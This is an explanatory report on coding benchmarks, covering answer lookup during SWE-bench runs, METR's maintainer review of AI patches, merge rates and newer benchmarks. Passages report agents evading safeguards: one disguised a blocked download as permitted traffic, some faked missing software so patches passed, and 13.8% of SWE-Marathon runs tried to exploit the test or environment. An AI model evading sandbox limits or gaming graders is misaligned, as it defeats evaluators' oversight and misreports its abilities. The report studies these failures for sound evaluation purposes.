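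The contrast is even greater in the share of tasks failed, which falls by 63% with open access (from 23.7% to 8.8%) but by only 25% with restricted access (from 23.9% to 18.0%). Most of the improvement with restricted access came with Claude Opus 4.7. The gain from 4.7 to 4.8 was 6.4 points with open access and 1.6 with restricted access, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The 60% figure depends on the effort setting. At "high", two steps below the maximum for Claude Opus 4.8, the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 is 7.0 points with open access and 4.0 with restricted access. Restricting access therefore removes about 42% of the gain at that setting. A model that works longer has more time both to solve the problem and to look for the answer. For Claude Opus 4.8, going from low to maximum effort adds 11.7 points with open access and 7.7 with restricted access.

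OpenAI's models follow a different pattern. When Cursor restricted access, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 at the highest effort level Jain lists for them. GPT-5.5 scored about a point lower than GPT-5.4 in both set-ups, so lookup neither made GPT-5.5 look like an improvement nor hid a real improvement.

Rankings changed as well. Of the 18 combinations of model and effort that Jain lists, Composer 2.5 ranked ninth with open access, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, and last with restricted access.

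The 60% figure covers only two models on one benchmark, so it can't be applied to the whole rise in coding scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 76% with almost no help from lookup, and later models have also done very well without access to the answers. On Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in a set-up whose only network connection was to the model itself. That score isn't comparable with Claude Opus 4.8's 73.0%, because Dan and colleagues had also repaired or removed many unfair tasks. Claude Opus 5 may also have memorised some of the fixes in training, but it got close to the maximum without looking them up.

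### How well evaluators can close access

A "closed" set-up can still let a model find the answer. CAIS hid the later history and blocked GitHub's main addresses, but warned that stronger models might find other routes. Cursor blocked everything except package registries, the sites where programmers download published software. A registry may offer a newer release that contains the fix, and o3 obtained later code this way in CAISI's tests. Cursor's restricted scores may therefore still include some answers that models looked up.

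Blocking the network, however, may make scores too low, because it also prevents an agent from reading documentation that would help it solve the task honestly. Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped only slightly, which suggests that such documentation helped that model little, but newer models may make better use of it.

Dan and colleagues used the strictest set-up and found that some agents still tried to get around its restrictions. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a forbidden download as permitted traffic, but the harness blocked it. In a few other runs, agents that couldn't download some software made a fake version of it. Their patches passed when the grader ran in the same container, where the fake was still present, but failed when the researchers applied them to a fresh copy of the repository and ran the tests again.

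Another option is to leave access open and discard runs in which the agent cheated. Snorkel AI (2026) does this on its leaderboard for the benchmark Senior SWE-bench. In an earlier version, the rule removed 12 of the 100 tasks. Snorkel AI now gives each model three attempts at a task, which makes an honest attempt more likely, and the rule removes only 5 tasks. This method depends on catching the cheating. It could also inflate the score of a model that looks for answers mainly when a task is too hard for it, because the rule discards those attempts.

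### When looking up a fix invalidates a score

Programmers look things up all the time. If a newer version of a library already contained the fix for a bug, an engineer who worked it out again would be wasting time. An agent that can find that fix and adapt it to older code is more helpful than one that can't. In many of these runs, the agent may also have broken no rule, because nobody had told it not to search.

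Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how the test works, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. This definition does not assign blame, so a lookup can be reasonable behaviour and still invalidate the score.

Whether a model should have access to a piece of information during the test depends on whether that information would exist in the situation the score is supposed to predict. An engineer starting on a new bug would have the documentation, old discussions and the project's earlier history, but not the finished fix. A score that depends on retrieving finished fixes is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a problem that nobody has solved yet, which is what most readers take a SWE-bench score to measure. It would be a fair measure of how well an agent can find existing fixes and apply them to older versions.

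Jain wants evaluators to decide what they are measuring, design the harness for it and describe the set-up when they report a score. He doesn't recommend blocking the internet in every test. He prefers tasks from private code, because agents can then use the web as they would at work without finding the answer there. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for the kinds of faults found in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks.

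## Would the project accept the code? METR's review by maintainers

A model can work out a fix without access to the answer, pass every grading test and still write code that the project would reject. Maintainers read a change as well as test it, because they will have to maintain the code for years. In django-11099, a maintainer would probably reject the clumsier patch with a separate rule for newlines and ask for the two-line change.

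In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's grading tests. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after it adjusted for how strict they were with human work.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models that Epoch AI ran before upgrading its harness in February 2026. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and all except GPT-5 were Anthropic's.

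The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories restored to their state before each fix. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also rated each patch's progress towards an acceptable change, from 0 to 100%. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The maintainers saw different models' patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient over the rounds.

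Two of the rules favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although a real project would usually require them, and it removed leftover debugging files from the patches.

Of the 296 AI-written patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be failed patches that METR used to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. These covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one. METR therefore assumed in its main results that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. However, METR didn't choose the patches at random, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, so a substantial number of the tests could still be too strict.

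### Why METR divides by 68%

Two maintainers can disagree about whether the same patch is good enough. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human developers' original fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about minor remaining work, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change.

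Since the maintainers turned down a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted, a raw acceptance rate would make the models look worse than they are. METR therefore reports each score as a share of the human baseline:

adjusted score = raw acceptance rate / 68%

If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. A score of 100% would mean that they accept its patches as often as they accept the human fixes. The adjustment doesn't change the automated scores, because every human fix passes the tests.

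The baseline depends on only 47 patches, so its 95% range is wide, from about 55% to 81%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The baseline is also a demanding standard, because the human fixes are final versions that contributors could revise after review, while the models submitted a first attempt. Nobody knows how many human first drafts these maintainers would have accepted.

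### A gap of 24 points

The adjusted scores from maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The "roughly half" figure follows from these numbers. Five models each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts, about 56%, passed the tests. Subtracting 34.9 points leaves about 21%, so the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the passing patches. Dividing by the human baseline raises this to about 55%. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, used the unadjusted figures and reported that maintainers rejected between half and two thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model. Those figures are correct, but they don't account for maintainers also rejecting some human fixes.

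There would still be a gap if the baseline were different. It would be about 18 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change. The models' scores were again about half of their automated scores, so disagreements over final details don't fully explain the result.

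The size of the gap does depend on the project:

| Project | Maintainers | Gap in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 5.2 |

The pytest project may have higher standards, or its reviewer may be unusually strict, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations because pytest had only one reviewer. The gap exists in all three projects, but four reviewers are too few to estimate its size across open-source software.

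Other features of the review could have moved the result in either direction. The maintainers had no continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each change, so they had to judge the code by reading it. Some may have recognised the old human fixes, which would make the human baseline too high and the models look worse. The models may also have memorised some of those fixes, which would help them win a maintainer's approval as much as pass a test.

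### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted the rejections into three main groups. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs in their core functionality. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest were rejected for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions.

Only the last group is about style. The other two contain wrong patches that passed the tests, like the seaborn patch that failed when an x value was missing. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* says METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Some of these rejections could be mistaken, since the maintainers couldn't run the tests, but earlier studies of lenient tests also found many wrong patches.

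Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher. On the additional tasks, its patches fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

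GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, which would give them nearly the same benchmark score. But METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

### Whether acceptance rose more slowly than scores

METR also found that acceptance by maintainers, after adjustment, rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would still appear about one time in twelve, and METR calls the result weak evidence that the rates differ.

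If the comparison includes only models that set a record when they came out, which leaves out GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year. The standard error is 12.1, so acceptance could actually have risen faster than the scores. The result also varied by project, with acceptance rising more slowly than the automated score for Sphinx and pytest but faster for scikit-learn.

Even a real difference of 9.6 points a year would not mean that passing patches were getting worse. Suppose the automated score gains g points a year and raw acceptance gains m. METR reports a difference of 15.5 points a year before adjustment and 9.6 after it:

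g − m = 15.5

g − m/0.68 = 9.6

Solving these gives a rise of about 28 points a year for the automated score and, after adjustment, about 18 for acceptance, a difference of about 10 points. If maintainers had accepted a constant 55% of passing patches, acceptance would have risen 55% as fast as the automated score, or about 15 points a year, and the difference would have been larger, at about 13 points. The gap in points can widen simply because there are more passing patches to reject, even if their quality stays the same.

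The data can't show that progress stopped, either. Four of the five models came out within about seven months of each other in 2025, which is too short a period to measure a trend with so few patches.

### Would better prompts or one round of review close the gap?

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. A human contributor can revise a patch and resubmit it after a maintainer requests changes, but the models never received the maintainers' comments. METR also thinks better prompting could resolve many of the code-quality problems. This argument is strong for faults that one comment can fix, but weaker for core faults, because someone has to notice them first and the reviewer may be the only person who does.

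METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) gives a rough idea of the work involved. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The developers' solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of problem.

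| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code-quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Problems other than those with core function were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed. None of the four passing patches was ready to merge, but that is weak evidence about passing patches in general. Even if half of all such patches were ready, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four fell short. The reviewers were also METR's own researchers, and they knew that a model had written the code.

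All four passing attempts had too few tests, a fault that METR later told the maintainers to overlook. If METR had asked them to apply their usual rules, the 2026 study would probably have shown a larger gap.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, and at least 15 minutes for every patch. The average is about a third of the time the whole task had taken. METR describes the estimates as very rough, but they suggest that the model had done most of the work and left a substantial amount to do.

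The prompt told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run any formatting checks the project had, yet three of the four passing patches still had formatting or typing errors. METR suggests that prompts written for each project, with good examples, might work better than a general instruction.

Newer models may also need less help. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who worked on the 2026 study, argues that when capabilities double every three to six months, even gaps of two to ten times close quickly. That range includes the roughly sevenfold gap METR found when it converted the two kinds of score into time horizons. But his argument depends on the ability to write acceptable code improving as fast as other capabilities, and the study's trend data are too noisy to confirm that it does.

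### Merge standards applied to 2026 models

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers created from their own projects, each with a list of criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and the score of any other patch depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets.

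The prompt includes the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, so the benchmark partly tests the argument about prompting. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. Guidelines alone were not enough. But Cognition set out to make these tasks hard, so the scores can't be compared with acceptance rates for the short fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

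Code can be rejected over a small detail. In one example, a C++ project wanted a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, for printing every warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method, `std::cerr`, for the rest. The output is the same as if it had used `LOG_WARNING()` throughout. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is still enough to reject the code, because if the project later sent warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. The objection is reasonable, but the task description doesn't state this requirement explicitly, and one reviewer comment would probably be enough to get the problem fixed.

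Scores have risen since. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 53.3% on version 1.1, and at 45.5% and 42.8% on the harder version 2.0. Any patch with a blocker scores zero and no patch can score above 100%, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in more than half of its attempts on version 1.1.

That is encouraging for the newest models, but no maintainer read their patches. Tests, automated checks and a language model apply the criteria, so the result depends on how closely they match a maintainer's judgement. Cognition keeps the tasks private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info".

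*SWE-Gate* (2026), another benchmark, avoids some of the subjectivity of an individual reviewer's judgment. It takes extra requirements that maintainers raised while reviewing real pull requests, such as compatibility with existing code, and turns them into tests separate from those for the reported problem. Many patches that fixed the problem violated these requirements, which supports METR's main finding.

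### Pull requests that projects really merged

Developers already submit large numbers of AI-written pull requests to open-source projects, and the projects accept most of them. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left the rest open. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports a merge rate of 65.0% for bug fixes, the closest match to SWE-bench tasks.

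These averages depend heavily on one product. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote almost two thirds of the 33,596 pull requests, and projects merged 82.6% of Codex's requests. The merge rate was 59.0% for Claude Code and 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot. Without Codex, the overall rate falls to about 51%.

The 65% for bug fixes is much higher than the unadjusted acceptance rate of under 40% in METR's study. Feedback may well explain part of the difference, since contributors can revise real pull requests. But the people using the agents choose which tasks to give them and which results to submit, and they may have the right to merge the changes themselves. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared agents' and humans' pull requests meant to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the agents' and 65% of the humans'. The median time to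 merge was 0.03 hours (less than two minutes) for the agents' pull requests and 2.65 hours for the humans'. Two minutes is hardly enough for an independent review, although someone may have checked the code before opening the pull request.

Whether a project merges a change also depends on who submits it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 human and AI-written pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the strongest influence on whether projects merged them. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), projects merged 89.7% of the pull requests that their most established contributors wrote without AI, but about 73% of those written with it. Among people who had not previously owned any of the code, the merge rate was higher with AI (84.8%) than without it (78.4%). These differences make it hard to use merge rates to measure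 how good the models are.

A merge also doesn't guarantee that the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes that agents had written to improve performance. Eighteen improved it, while nine made no significant difference or made the program slower.

Agents' changes also need fixes somewhat more often after merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times the odds for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent made about 70% of these fixes. Much of the correction that METR's study left out therefore happens in practice, some of it after the merge.

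The standard for accepting code may be changing. ezyang (2026), who has long helped outside contributors get changes into the machine-learning library PyTorch, writes that poor AI-written pull requests have overwhelmed many projects. Some now refuse all outside contributions. Those projects would reject even a good patch from a stranger's agent, so merge rates could fall while the code improves.

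## Harder coding benchmarks after SWE-bench, and how much room they leave

By mid-2026, the best models solved nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, where scores had also climbed quickly. Companies and researchers have since built harder tests, several with graders that check more than whether the code works. The best systems still fail many of the new tasks, partly because developers often choose tasks that current models fail.

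DeepSWE comes from Datacurve, the company that regraded SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks are original, and Epoch AI notes that nobody has submitted the solutions to the projects concerned. SWE Atlas, by Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI, covers work other than fixing bugs. *SWE-Marathon*, by Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), sets whole projects, such as writing a C compiler or a copy of the chat program Slack. Terminal-Bench tests work on a command line, including some outside programming, such as engineering drawings. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents tasks in private code licensed from companies. The newest of the six is *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, by Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) at Toptal, which hires out freelance engineers. Members of Toptal's network wrote the tasks.

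| Benchmark | Task source | Number and size of tasks | Grader | Secrecy | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas | Experts, using 18 open-source repositories | 284 questions, test-writing tasks and refactorings | Tests, plus checklists that a language model applies | Public | 43.5%, GPT-5.4 (May 2026) |
| SWE-Marathon | 11 engineers | 20 projects, estimated at 40 to 400 expert hours each | Hidden tests, speed limits and checks of the user interface | Public tasks, hidden tests | Under 30% (June 2026) |
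| DeepSWE 1.1 | Written from scratch for 91 open-source repositories | 113 long tasks | Hidden, hand-written tests of behaviour | Solutions never merged | 74.1%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Community contributors | 66 tasks, up to 8 hours per attempt | Tests of the final result | Public, with internet access | 64.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
| Real-SWE | Private company code | 10 tasks, often across several services | Hidden checks | Private | 38.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
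| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Toptal's engineers, almost always using open-source code | 100 tasks, median solution 471 lines | Weighted checks with partial credit | 76 of 100 tasks private | 67.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 (November 2026) |

The first two scores are probably out of date, because Raghavendra and colleagues tested no models newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Desai and colleagues tested none newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The DeepSWE score comes from Datacurve's own runs. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that compiles scores, also lists the 79.0% that Meta reported for its own model, Muse Wonder.

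### How ExpertCrowd-SWE grades a change

The median ticket in ExpertCrowd-SWE has 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 in the original SWE-bench. To keep answers out of training data, Toptal barred task authors from using bugs that already had a public fix. Most tasks start from code dated August or September 2026.

For each task, the author writes a list of criteria, typically about ten, with weights that add up to 100%. Most are automated checks of what the program does when used through its public functions. A model should therefore pass even if it gives an internal function a different name, unlike in pylint-4551. A language model judges some criteria in 10 of the tasks, but those criteria make up less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight.

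A patch earns the weights of the criteria it meets, subject to two further rules. As in FrontierCode, authors can mark essential criteria as blockers, but failing one caps a patch's score, for example at 60%, instead of reducing it to zero. Some tasks also have "gates", conditions such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged, and a patch that fails a gate scores zero. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and cᵢ is how fully the patch meets it, from 0 to 1, the score is

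- 0, if any gate fails
- the smaller of Σwᵢcᵢ and the cap, if a blocker fails
- Σwᵢcᵢ, otherwise

For example, on a hypothetical task with a cap of 60%, a patch that meets criteria worth 85% scores 85% if the criteria it misses are minor and 60% if they include a blocker. If the patch also edited the project's tests and a gate forbids that, it scores zero.

Vrdoljak and colleagues emphasise that about one run in ten lost credit to these rules. The effect on the total is modest, though, as blockers and gates account for only 3.7 of the 32.7 points Claude Opus 5.5 lost. They can matter a great deal on single tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in every run of a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a library for running background work, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%.

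The authors also had to test their graders. Every grader must give the reference solution full marks, and must give zero to the untouched code and to a change that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the tasks come with additional control patches, which the grader has to classify correctly:

| Control patch | Required result | Tasks that have one |
|---|---|---|
| A different but correct solution | Pass | 35 |
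| A cheat, such as editing the tests or switching off the feature under test | Fail | 30 |
| A lazy or empty attempt | Low score | 42 |

These controls target the faults that OpenAI's audits found in older benchmarks. The first kind catches tests that accept only the author's design, and the other two catch tests that are too lenient. But 65 tasks have no alternative solution, and one alternative can't represent every reasonable design. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit the graders. One task worth auditing asks for a new output format in a compiler called CirC. All seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on it, which could mean that the task is very hard or that the grader rejects nearly everything.

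### Why 67.3% is not a resolve rate

ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit, and its headline figure is the average score. A patch that does 90% of the work might score 90%, but it would score zero on SWE-bench. The closest equivalent to SWE-bench's resolve rate is the share of runs that earned full credit, which is far lower than the average score.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | Tasks with full credit in all five |
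|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5's runs that fell short of full credit still earned about 55% of the marks on average, since (67.3 − 26.6)/73.4 is 0.55. Partial credit helps tell weaker models apart, because four of the seven models earned full credit in under 4% of their runs. It is less useful for judging whether a change is ready to merge, because a patch with 80% of the marks might need only one more review comment, or it might have a flaw that takes longer to find than writing the whole patch would have taken.

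An answer to a SWE Atlas question about a codebase passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist of about ten. In one task, an agent had to explain why the email service SimpleLogin sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the program, reproduced the fault and traced several replies, but it failed because it never tried an address that matched no contact. A model that satisfied each of ten items 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 60% of such tasks (0.95¹⁰).

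Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* scores the same runs in two ways, which shows how much the scoring rule matters. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 61.8% of the tasks if the code only has to work, but 39.3% if two language models must also find it concise enough, consistent with the project's style and good enough compared with an expert's solution. About a third of the model's working solutions therefore fail on quality. This fits METR's finding that maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests, although here the judges are language models.

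Benchmarks also differ in which attempts they count. DeepSWE counts a run that exceeds the time limit as a failure. Vrdoljak and colleagues instead replaced runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. Counting those 27 as zeros would lower Claude Opus 5.5's score by roughly 3 points, which is nearly all of its lead.

### Keeping the tasks that models fail

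Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final 100 tasks for being difficult for current models. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 team picked tasks that would keep the leading models below 50%, according to Snorkel AI. Choosing hard tasks is sensible, because tasks that every model solves can't show which is better. But this selection also guarantees low starting scores and accounts for part of the later rise.

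In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000 candidate tasks and runs model A once on each. The model always solves 600, never solves 200, and solves the other 200 half the time. It therefore passes 700 and fails 300, and the developer keeps the 300 failures as the benchmark. Later, the developer tests a newer model, B, and a human engineer.

| | All 1,000 candidates | The 300 tasks kept |
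|---|---|---|
| Model A, first run | 70% | 0% |
| Model A, second run | 70% | 17% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% |
| Engineer | 65% | 60% |

Model A scores 17 points higher on its second run without having improved, because 100 of the 300 tasks are ones it failed the first time through bad luck, and it now solves about half of them. Model B beats model A by 10 points across all the candidate tasks but by 33 points on the benchmark, because the developer removed the tasks model A had solved, on which model B could only tie or do worse.

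The engineer's scores show why a model's low score on a new benchmark doesn't measure how far the model is from human ability. The engineer scores far higher than model A on the benchmark, but model A solves more of the original 1,000 tasks. The benchmark contains only tasks that model A failed, and nobody removed the tasks that the engineer finds hard.

Real selection is usually milder than this. Developers may run several trials, use more than one model and keep some tasks that models can solve. They seldom publish results for the tasks they rejected, so outsiders can't calculate the size of the effect.

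### Terminal-Bench's rise in three months

Terminal-Bench 3.0 opened in July 2026 with a top score of 34.4%. By late September, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 64.8% on version 4.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. About a third of that 30-point rise came from changes to the benchmark. The August revision gave agents eight hours for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every current model solved them every time. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on the old version and 44.5% on the new one, where it was the best of the July models.

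Removing tasks can't explain much of Claude Fable 5's gain. It solved the equivalent of 25 of the 74 tasks on version 3.0. Every model had solved two of the eight tasks removed. If Claude Fable 5 had solved none of the other six, it would have scored only 35% on the remaining 66. Longer time limits and repaired tasks are more likely explanations, though chance may have contributed a few points. Terminal-Bench changes the first digit of its version number when developers need to rerun their models, so scores from 3.0 and 4.0 shouldn't be plotted as a single trend.

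The remaining 20 points are a real rise on a fixed set of tasks. Comparing the same two models on version 4.0 and the much easier version 2.1 can show how a test's difficulty affects the apparent speed of progress. GPT-6 Astra's score on version 2.1 comes from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

| | Version 2.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 78.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 87.4% | 58.2% |
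| Gain in points | 8.5 | 34.6 |
| Reduction in failures | 40% | 45% |

Progress looks four times as large on the harder version when measured in points, but it is nearly the same on both versions when measured by the share of failures eliminated. The invented example is similar, with failures falling by 33% on all the candidate tasks and by 40% on the tasks kept. The share of failures eliminated is therefore a safer measure when a benchmark's developers have selected tasks for difficulty. The gain between these two models, released about three months apart, is large by either measure.

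Progress on the newest version, 4.1, has since been small, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the lead at 65.8%, according to Snorkel AI.

### What current models still get wrong

Models often fall short on larger changes. Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, where the fixes are short, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 finished only about a quarter of its attempts on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where the changes are larger. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, because the developers of ExpertCrowd-SWE also selected tasks for difficulty and its graders check more requirements.

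Real-SWE tests whether agents can work out a company's rules. In its sample task, invoices are going out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service and some collect no tax, while exempt customers never pay tax. The instruction includes these rules but not where the code keeps each business's settings or how it records exemptions. Specific Labs lets its graders check only behaviour that the instruction states or that an agent could reasonably discover.

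Specific Labs argues that the tasks are hard because of this company-specific context. The low scores are consistent with that, but the tasks also involve several connected services, which could also explain the scores. Giving agents the same tasks with the relevant rules written out would help separate the two causes. Senior SWE-Bench already allows this kind of comparison because it has a version of each task with extra hints.

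In many failed runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long tasks, Desai and colleagues found that the agent stopped too soon, declared the task impossible or didn't check its work properly. In 13.8% of runs, the agent tried to exploit the test or its environment. These failures are serious, but a score just under 30% is impressive because each task would take an expert at least 40 hours by its author's estimate, and agents have at most 10.

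Training models for long runs may improve such scores quickly. *Marathoner* (2026) describes a small, 9-billion-parameter model trained to keep working on long tasks, and reports that it outscored Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon. The result is the developers' own, and it comes from a set of 20 tasks, so each task is worth 5 points.

Most of these benchmarks also start each task from code that someone else wrote. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) instead gives the agent a series of large requests, each building on the code it wrote for the previous ones. Untidy code that passes the first tests can then cause problems in later requests, as it would in a real project.

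Models are also inconsistent across repeated runs. GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of its attempts on SWE Atlas but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of the tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but every time on only 9. Someone who can recognise the correct patch among five would get much more from the model than someone who has to rely on the first, but at work they would have to do so without a hidden grader.

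### Small task sets and missing human baselines

Several of these benchmarks are too small to rank the leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31 of its 80 runs on Real-SWE and GPT-6 Astra passed 27, but the runs repeat the same ten tasks. If a model either always solved a task or never did, the standard error of a score near 39% would be about 15 points (√(0.39 × 0.61/10)). Even with 100 tasks, Vrdoljak and colleagues could not establish that Claude Opus 5.5 was better than GPT-6 Astra. Choosing a different set of similar tasks would typically change the models' scores more than rerunning the same ones.

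DeepSWE has the opposite problem. Datacurve's leaderboard puts GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%, but GPT-6 Astra is 24 points ahead on ExpertCrowd-SWE and 39 points ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Different harnesses may explain some of these gaps, but DeepSWE is probably missing a real difference between the models. A benchmark can stop separating some strong models well before their scores approach 100%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page still lists the benchmark as not saturated, and the higher scores developers have since reported suggest that some room is left.

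Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Toptal and Scale AI sell the work of human experts, so they benefit if tasks written by experts prove hard for models. AI developers benefit from high scores, and some report their own. These interests don't show that any particular score is wrong, but outsiders can't check Real-SWE's tasks or most of ExpertCrowd-SWE's for faults.

The score tables for all six benchmarks list only AI systems. The reference solution gets full marks by definition, so a score of 67.3% doesn't mean a model is two thirds as good as an engineer. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the person who wrote the solution knew the project well and also wrote the grader. An engineer new to the code, with only the 148-word ticket, would probably miss some of the criteria too. SWE-Marathon's 40 to 400 hours are estimates, which can be far off, as METR's timings on SWE-bench showed. Toptal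 has released 24 of its tasks, and engineers who have never seen those projects could attempt them to provide a human score to compare with the models' scores.

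## From benchmark scores to forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasters often extend trends in benchmark scores to predict what later models will be able to do. These forecasts depend heavily on the scale they use, and a percentage is a poor scale.

### Why percentages extrapolate badly

The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 74.9% about a year later. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in March 2026 and 117% in August 2026. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the trend must level off, but the percentages alone don't show where.

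A perfect score would also set only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that solved all 500 tasks might have only just managed it, or it might be capable of far harder work. A score of 97% is not much more informative.

Exam designers have a standard way to deal with this. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each test taker has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of success is a logistic function of the difference:

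p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

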